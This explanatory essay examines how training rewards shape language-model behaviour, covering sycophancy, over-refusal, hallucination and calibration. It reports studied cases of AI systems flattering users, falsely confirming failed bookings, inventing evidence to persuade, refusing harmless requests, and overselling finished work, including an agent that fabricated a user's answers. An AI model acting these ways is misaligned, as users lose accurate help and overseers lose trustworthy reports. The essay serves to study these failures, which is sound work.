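A weak preference can have a large effect if training pushes hard on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that maximises reward while penalising departures from the starting model. In the simplest case, all replies that agree with a user's false belief get one score and all corrections get another. If the starting model agrees with probability $p$, and agreement scores $\Delta$ points higher, the trained model agrees with probability $p'$, where

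$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\beta\Delta}$$

and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes for reward. Take a model that agrees 30% of the time and raters who favour agreement 60% to 40%, so that $\Delta$ is about 0.4. With $\beta = 1$ the model ends up agreeing 39% of the time, and with $\beta = 5$ it agrees 76% of the time. If raters favour corrections, $\Delta$ is negative and the same training reduces sycophancy. A model that never agrees with false beliefs has nothing to amplify.

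In practice, scores vary among agreeing replies and among corrections, so the averages don't reliably predict whether training will increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase it even if corrections score better on average.

However, most sycophancy may not begin with rewards for approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using copies the developers had released after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons between models and tests, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points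 on one test of OLMo 3, came from a final stage of RL with verifiable rewards.

The three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Stronger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of their fine-tuning data, so some of the influence of approval may have been indirect. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its RL began. Some forms of it increased during RL, and they argue that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out. Rewarding approval can therefore leave existing sycophancy in place as well as create it.

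### Learning which users to flatter

A model trained on thumbs-up data can learn what pleases a particular kind of user. Williams and colleagues studied this about five months before the GPT-4o update. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

In one setting, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described harmful urges, such as a wish to return to drugs. Only 2% of them would reward encouragement, and the others preferred sound advice. Because no single style of reply would have pleased both groups, the model learned to tell them apart, encouraging the 2% and advising the others properly.

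The researchers tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot began talking users out of making the trip. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity but did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. Those tests also failed to distinguish the model that targeted the 2% from the original, since they contained few of the cues that set off the harmful replies.

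Williams and colleagues designed some of their simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment can't show how common such people are. But it shows that a small minority of users can be enough to shape what a model learns, and that this influence can be hard to see in average scores.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

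The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But in an early assessment, it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also saw the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

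Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but such changes can still fail in combination. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 10 points above a flattering one, and two changes each add 6 points to the flattering reply. With either change alone, the candid reply still leads by 4 points, but with both it trails by 2, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights of the reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

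OpenAI's automated evaluations before launch looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No launch test tracked sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

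The user trial was a weak check on this mistake. The measures OpenAI lists for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new reward already used. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. The testers' unease was more informative because it did not come from that feedback.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it added that it would test for sycophancy before launches and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics looked good.

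### Accident or commercial choice?

Some evidence suggests that business incentives explain chatbots' flattery better than a training accident does. Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to benefit when sycophancy keeps people using a product, while users bear most of the risk. Kerr long ago listed hypocrisy among the reasons for rewarding the wrong behaviour, and a company that preaches candour while rewarding approval would be an example.

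OpenAI's conduct doesn't fit the strongest version of this charge, that it set out to flatter users. The Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's primary reward signal had discouraged it too, and the company withdrew the update within days. A company that wanted a flattering chatbot would have had little reason to do any of this, unless the public reaction had changed its mind. That is hard to rule out firmly because almost everything known about the decision comes from OpenAI.

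A weaker version of the charge is harder to dismiss. OpenAI chose to reward responses that users liked, then launched the update because users liked it, against the guidance in its written rules and the advice of some testers. User approval is a commercial measure as well as a rough measure of helpfulness, so the company could select for flattery without wanting it. Its stated goal was sound, but its measure was partly wrong, and other changes in the update removed some of the protection against that error. It is fair to call the result an accident, but it came from decisions the company made.

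### Rewarding persuasion alone

A reply can earn approval by being useful, pleasant or convincing. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues rewarded only the last of these. They turned historical trials at London's Old Bailey into a game in which one model, acting as prosecutor, had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade another model, acting as juror. The juror stated its probability of convicting after each turn. The prosecutor's reward was the final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

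The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps. Against a stubborn juror whose belief began at 10%, the average shift in belief rose from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also misrepresented genuine evidence more often and pressured the juror more, for example with "I urge you to update your belief". Invented claims also became more common when the models played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained in.

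Honest arguments could have earned reward too. Wei and colleagues classified the tactics used in 8,800 games. After adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model, they found that misrepresentation, coercion and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts in belief, but so were some acceptable tactics, including appeals to logic. Because the reward didn't distinguish acceptable tactics from unacceptable ones, the researchers conclude that training could favour whichever were easiest to find and exploit.

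That explanation is plausible because the untrained models already invented about one claim per game, so RL had something to strengthen. Inventing evidence also works whatever the record contains, while a good logical argument depends on what the record supports. But the study did not directly measure how easily the models discovered each tactic, and dishonest tactics may have spread partly because they worked better on this juror. Some of the inventions may not have been deliberate lies either, because the models became worse during training at recognising that their invented claims were false, even when asked outside the game.

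Several remedies had only a temporary or limited effect. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt and fine-tuning on clean examples both reduced the tactics at first, but the models soon returned to them during RL. Sometimes a model correctly identified a tactic as forbidden in its reasoning, then used it in its next message. Models trained to recognise fabrications became almost perfect at it but still used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

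Subtracting reward for each forbidden tactic worked better. After 200 steps, it had cut their use by 56.7% in the smaller model and 55.3% in the larger, though the models' persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. Adding clean examples from the stronger GPT-5.4-mini before RL increased the reductions to 72.1% and 60.5%, and the gains in persuasiveness to 31.0% and 48.5%. The examples seem to have helped the models find honest arguments that they did not find with the penalty alone. The true reductions may be smaller, because the model that flagged tactics for the penalty also counted them afterwards, so a prosecutor could have learned to evade detection when using the tactics as well as to use fewer of them.

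### Sycophancy in 2026

Current assistants still flatter users, and how often they do so depends heavily on the subject. Anthropic studied 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of such conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude can rarely settle questions in these two areas by pointing to a checkable fact.

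Information about the user can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The models received no further training, so even a model with a well-chosen reward could become more sycophantic when its developer adds a memory feature.

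Such rates depend on how researchers measure them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one sycophancy test, cites evidence that phrasing a user's message as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the result. It also notes that many studies rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against human perceptions of sycophancy. Anthropic's 9% is therefore more useful for comparing topics than for ranking Claude against other models.

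Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophancy made people less willing to act considerately towards others, more dependent on the model, more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident. In another experiment, it misled beginners trying to solve problems. They also cite lawsuits against OpenAI over cases including reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. A thumbs-up given seconds after a reply can't reflect harm that develops over weeks, which is one reason OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction is hard to keep.

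## What did rewarding refusals teach?

User approval can't teach a chatbot which requests to turn down, because someone who wants instructions for a bomb will be pleased to get them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) observed in *Constitutional AI* that a model trained only to be helpful will also help with harmful requests. Developers therefore reward refusals separately.

### How developers train refusals

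Developers start by sorting prompts into harmful and harmless. Many first use supervised fine-tuning on harmful prompts paired with refusals. In RL, a grader then gives a high score for declining a harmful request and a low score for answering it. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes detailed grading rules. A "hard" refusal should be brief, while a "soft" refusal, used for cases such as a question about suicide, should be sympathetic. Neither may contain threats or insults, and any reply loses marks for mentioning the safety policy.

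A separate reward for helpfulness on harmless prompts pulls the other way. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, train on both kinds of prompt so that the model doesn't collapse into refusing everything. Leaving out the parts specific to their method, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[r_{\text{safe}}] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[r_{\text{help}}]$$

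which is the average safety score on harmful prompts plus the average helpfulness score on harmless ones. The table shows what happens without the second term, if a refusal counts as safe and an answer as helpful.

| Request | Reply | Score if only harmful requests count | Score if both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refused | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful | Answered | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Refused | Not counted | 0 |
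| Harmless | Answered | Not counted | 1 |

If a score counts only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets 100%. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones gets 95%, although it is far more useful. If the score counts equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the more useful model gets 95% and the one that refuses everything gets 50%.

Testing a model on both harmful and harmless prompts can still miss harmless requests that look dangerous. For instance, Kim and Kumar took their harmless prompts from ordinary instruction-following tasks. A model can do well on those and on plainly harmful prompts without ever encountering a harmless question that sounds harmful. Its response to such a question then depends on how it generalises.

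### Anthropic's evasive assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that many versions of Anthropic's assistant gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. They recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model could probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognising harmful requests and giving a reply like "I can't answer that".

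The way Anthropic collected its data made better replies hard to learn. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, which helped the researchers explore its weaknesses. These choices showed the reward model what to avoid, but not what an excellent response to a harmful request looks like, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the person out of it. A flat refusal scored well just for being less harmful than the alternative. Bai and colleagues later wrote that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness, and that one objectionable question could leave the assistant evasive for the rest of a conversation.

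Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues then replaced the human harmlessness labels with judgements from a model, which compared replies against about ten written principles. They trained the reward model on these judgements. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant, which explained its objections instead of dodging the question. They had been told to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so their preference is better evidence that the method achieved its aim than that users in general would prefer the assistant.

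Evasion can also be harder to spot. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some models, instead of openly refusing harmful requests, give sham answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong or harmless.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The first dedicated test for it, *XSTest* (2023), contains 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, calling the question "not meaningful". *XSTest* attributes such failures to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to particular words and phrases.

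Suppose 90 of 100 training prompts containing "blow up" are harmful, and the model can't yet tell which ones. If each correct decision earns a reward of 1, refusing all the prompts earns 90 and answering them all earns 10. Even though the reward is correct for every prompt, the model earns more by refusing them all until it learns to distinguish the harmless ones.

Over-refusal can also arise without a reward. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning of small models on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two of them resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of similar-looking harmless prompts rose above 20%. The proposed explanation is that a model represents harmful prompts in similar ways, so a refusal learned on one carries over to the others and to any harmless prompt with a similar representation.

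Reward models can add to the problem. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained only on helpfulness judgements with others trained only on harmlessness judgements. The harmlessness models did better overall but worse on prompts that should be answered, including *XSTest*'s safe prompts.

Recent models have almost stopped failing *XSTest*, but they still refuse many prompts in harder collections. In August 2026, Jordan ran six models on several such tests for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The figures below are the percentages of supposedly harmless prompts that each model refused, counting only responses that two judge models both classed as refusals.

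| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

The two harder collections consist of prompts chosen to look unsafe, so these rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. Some of the prompts may also be less harmless than labeled. A separate filter stopped a further 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model refused. These blocks are not evidence of what training taught the model, although they look like over-refusal to a user.

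A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model is good at recognising danger, either. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, or a "dual-use" target such as a toxin, where the same knowledge could serve research or an attack. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

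The researchers used Youden's J to measure how well the models distinguished the versions. Here, J is essentially the refusal rate on dual-use targets minus the rate on ordinary ones, so a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting dual-use targets. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason, which suggests that a filter or a fixed template played a part here too.

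### Could a cautious rule teach self-protection?

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, suggests that training on a cautious rule could teach a broader trait as well as cause unnecessary refusals. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, similar to the 2022 assistant's habit. If training enforces this rule even in unusual cases where the recommendation doesn't serve the person, it might teach Claude that it is the kind of entity that puts covering itself ahead of the needs of the person it is talking to. Claude could then act on that trait in situations unrelated to the rule.

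This argument, like Anthropic's explanation of its cheating model, depends on training shaping a whole character. If training strengthens only a narrow habit, such as mentioning a therapist whenever a user sounds sad, the damage would be limited to tedious advice. The 2022 assistant's behaviour is consistent with both possibilities.

No published experiment seems to have tested the claim directly. A good way to test it would be to train two copies of a model on the same emotional conversations, one to recommend professional help every time and the other to recommend it only when it would benefit the person. Researchers would then compare the copies in unrelated situations where the model could put protecting itself ahead of the user's interests.

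Experiments have tested a related claim, that models generalise better when they learn the reasons for a behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up an unethical way to reach its goal. Misbehaviour in similar dilemmas fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found the same advantage in toy experiments, one of which tested whether a formatting rule learned on mathematics carried over to other prompts.

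In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) compared bare rules with two longer versions, one with explanations and the other with more detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting the rules to excuse harmful acts. In one model, such reinterpretation dropped from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

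But *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that adding reasons to the same rules made little difference when later RL rewarded breaking them. The only reason given in one version was that the constitution assigned the rules, and another version justified them by American interests, so more convincing reasons might have worked better.

These results make it plausible that how a model behaves in other situations depends on why it thinks it should follow a rule. They don't show that a cautious rule makes a model self-protective, because the experiments tested for harmful conduct, not excessive caution.

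### Replacing the refusal target

With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI began rewarding what it calls safe completions instead of the decision to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the earlier approach using two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, trained on refusals, fully answered the more neutrally worded request and flatly refused the other. Its sensitivity to wording could therefore endanger people as well as inconvenience them.

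The new reward assesses the reply. One reward model gives it a safety score $s$ from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more serious violations of OpenAI's policy. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two:

$$r = h \times s$$

Some invented scores show the effect.

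| Reply to a risky request | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A refusal target would reward the second and third replies equally, but multiplying the scores gives the bare refusal almost no reward. It also keeps the reward low for a seriously unsafe answer, however helpful the answer is. The last row shows a remaining weakness, which is that a minor violation can increase the reward if it makes the reply helpful enough.

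Besides changing the formula, OpenAI added fine-tuning examples with partial answers that left out dangerous detail. It also revised its policy on wrongdoing, which had depended on whether a request sought advice or instructions. The new policy depends on whether the reply would make harm materially easier, although the model should still refuse a user who states a clear intention to cause harm.

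Yuan and colleagues first compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use, an automated grader rated the safe-completion version safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use requests, and scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale on malicious ones. That large gain was partly a result of the study's design, because bare refusals got the lowest score and safe-completion training discouraged them.

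As a more independent check, human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote each reply. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, though those models differ in many ways besides safety training.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, controlled pair | 87% | 90% |
| More helpful, controlled pair | 30% | 53% |
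| Safe, o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful, o3 and GPT-5 | 32% | 56% |

Failures also became less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The only setback in the controlled comparison was that safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor, as one would expect from a reward that lets helpfulness make up for small violations.

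Few developers have replaced a measure and published a controlled comparison. This one suggests that the choice of measure caused much of the unhelpfulness, because the new training made replies more useful with little or no loss of safety. The fine-tuning examples changed along with the formula, so the comparison can't show how much the formula contributed on its own.

The benefit for plainly harmless requests is less certain. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on benign prompts rose only a little. OpenAI says it used safe completions in its GPT-5 models, yet a year later GPT-5 mini refused more than a third of the FalseReject prompts in Jordan's test. A version trained on refusals might have done worse, but nobody has published that comparison. The new reward still relies on a model to judge what is safe. If that model wrongly classifies a harmless answer as a violation, training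 will still favour refusal.

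## What does grading only the final answer teach about honesty?

Some questions, such as when someone was born, have a single right answer, so a program can grade the reply. The usual rule gives 1 point for the right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that admits ignorance therefore scores no better than one that invents a date.

### When guessing pays

Let $p$ be the model's chance of being right. Under the usual rule, a guess earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has the higher average reward whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a birthday picked at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the reward.

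Developers can change this by making errors cost something. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1, an answer earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p > t$. For a threshold of 75%, the cost is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

| Chance of being right | Answer, errors cost nothing | Answer, errors cost 3 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
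| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | +0.60 | 0 |

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, the model does best to answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

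Penalizing wrong answers also changes what a GRPO update reinforces. Suppose four rollouts on one question contain a right guess, two wrong guesses and an "I don't know". Under the usual rule, the mean reward is 0.25, and "I don't know" and the wrong guesses all get an advantage of −0.25. With a penalty of 3, the rewards are 1, −3, −3 and 0, the mean is −1.25, and "I don't know" gets an advantage of +1.25. The right guess still gets +2.25, but the wrong ones get −1.75 each, so the average advantage of guessing is negative.

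### Exam scoring and hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to explain hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently. The team, mostly from OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with pretraining. A model that imitates its training text has to distinguish valid statements from invalid ones, at least implicitly. They prove that its error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate at making this distinction. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the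 data contain no errors. The model therefore already guesses before RL begins, and RL can strengthen the habit.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't fully done so because developers compare models on benchmarks that favour guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score replies from 1 to 10, and under its criteria "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

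The team's later article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests how this scoring treats an attempt to reduce hallucination. The researchers gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They then added a check in which the model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two replies disagreed. Every model made fewer errors with the check, but accuracy also fell, so grading on accuracy alone made the check look harmful. When the researchers subtracted a point for each error, the models scored higher with the check than without it.

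| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score if errors cost 1 | Same score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who wanted to top an accuracy table would have left the check out. This is good evidence about what benchmarks reward, but only indirect evidence about what training taught these models, because the study involved no training. Benchmarks can influence training if developers use the scores to choose data, methods and models, which seems likely. But a developer can select models by accuracy and still penalize errors during training.

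The researchers also tried writing the scoring rule into each question, which they call an open rubric. The models withheld more answers as the implied penalty for errors rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time. If they had guessed only because the scoring favoured it, they should have stopped at these penalties. They either overestimated their chances of being right or had a habit of answering that the instruction didn't overcome.

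The arithmetic explains guessing better than it explains a confident tone. If a grader looks only for the right date, "possibly 7 March, but I'm not sure" gets the same score as "7 March". Some graders may mark a hedged answer wrong, which would discourage hedging. Otherwise the tone probably comes from elsewhere, such as raters who treat confidence as a sign of quality. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists training on human feedback and Kalai's account as separate explanations for hallucination.

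Xu and colleagues prove that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations still aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two claims are compatible because Xu's proof covers any mismatch between a model's output and the truth, which presumably includes "I don't know", even though that answer isn't a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only a fixed list of questions and simple sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Few people would want to use such a system, so developers have to decide how much usefulness to give up for fewer errors.

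That trade depends on the question. As the *Nature* article notes, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. The article's open rubrics avoid the problem by stating the penalty for a wrong answer, but users rarely do, and the authors accept that questions without a stated penalty are closer to real use. A model could learn to be careful when the prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't.

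### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Several groups have penalized errors in the training reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods that do this. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which implies that the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each size of penalty. A fixed penalty sets a single balance between accuracy and the share of questions answered, so a model trained for casual trivia would answer too readily in medicine. The paper's own method trains one model to follow different stated confidence targets, and largely preserves its general abilities.

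Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for calibration, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a penalty long used for judging forecasts. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it says 60%, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. In general the best it can do is to state its true chance $p$, which earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also has a reason to give its most likely answer.

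A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but it has no upper limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model could exploit this by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. With natural logarithms, that model would get a reward of 0, while an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19. Under the Brier version, the deliberate error still gets 0, but the honest model averages 0.25.

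Damani and colleagues produced a similar failure when they trained a model on the Brier score alone, with no reward for correctness. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but useless. Rewarding both correctness and calibration avoided this collapse. It also produced better-calibrated confidence than training the model only to abstain when unsure, because abstention training teaches the model whether its confidence is above a threshold but not by how much.

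*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found the same collapse. With a reward based only on the Brier score, the model got about 0.6% of questions right and abstained on 94%. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was under one percentage point. Reward functions that also scored correctness kept accuracy between 63% and 68%, but the gap widened to between 7 and 12 points. Under one of these mixed rewards, the model abstained on 3% of easy questions, 32% of medium ones and 53% of hard ones, which is much closer to what a developer would want.

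So developers can reward a model for being honest about its uncertainty without losing most of its ability, as long as they also reward correct answers. But both experiments used questions with known answers and measured a number attached to a single reply.

### From wrong answers to false reports

An agent makes many claims during a job, such as that it fixed a bug, ran the tests or deployed the code. Suppose a grader reads only its final report. A report of success scores 1 unless the grader notices that it is false, in which case it scores 0, the same as an honest "I couldn't finish". If the grader catches 60% of false reports, a false report still scores 0.4 on average. The arithmetic is the same as for guessing, with the chance of escaping notice in place of the chance of being right. If a caught false report scores −3 instead, lying scores better on average than admitting failure only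 when more than 75% of false reports escape notice.

This applies only if the model's report affects the reward. When the reward depends only on hidden tests of the code, falsely reporting "all tests pass" doesn't change it.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), by the research organisation Transluce, looked for false reports in real work. Transluce had Claude Opus 5 search transcripts from the public SWE-chat dataset and from its own staff's use of coding agents for overselling. An agent oversells when it gives the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the transcript supports, and an accurate report would have been easy to give.

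| Source | Sessions | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own use | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Flagrant cases included persistent overclaiming, invented results and reports that the agent's own reasoning showed to be false. Serious consequences included deploying untested code or hiding data loss. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict, and the researchers used the disagreements to revise the criteria.

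In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user and record the user's decisions. The question tool was broken and returned an empty reply to all sixteen questions. The agent invented an answer to each and saved them as the user's decisions. In a much milder case, an agent wrote and successfully deployed the code for a link in a website's menu, but listed the link under "Verified working" without being able to see the page.

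The 34.7% includes statements that were true but unchecked and claims the agent later corrected, so it is not a rate of lying. It also largely describes one model, since Claude Opus 4.6 produced more than three-quarters of the SWE-chat sessions. Transluce warns against comparing models because people used them for different tasks, and the same caution applies to the gap between the two sources.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a similar account of working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He says the models skipped the harder parts of large jobs and then presented long lists of accomplishments. Greenblatt blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. He guesses that training rewarded models for skipping parts where a failure would be obvious and not mentioning that they had skipped them.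 That would make sense, since a grader who can't check the work has to rely on how it looks. But Greenblatt is guessing from outside Anthropic, and nobody has tested his explanation by changing the grading.

### Admitting it when asked

Asking an agent directly sometimes gets a more accurate account. Greenblatt found that when asked whether it had completed the full instructions, Claude usually admitted at once that it hadn't. Claude could evidently tell this from its own record, although it may not have considered the question until asked.

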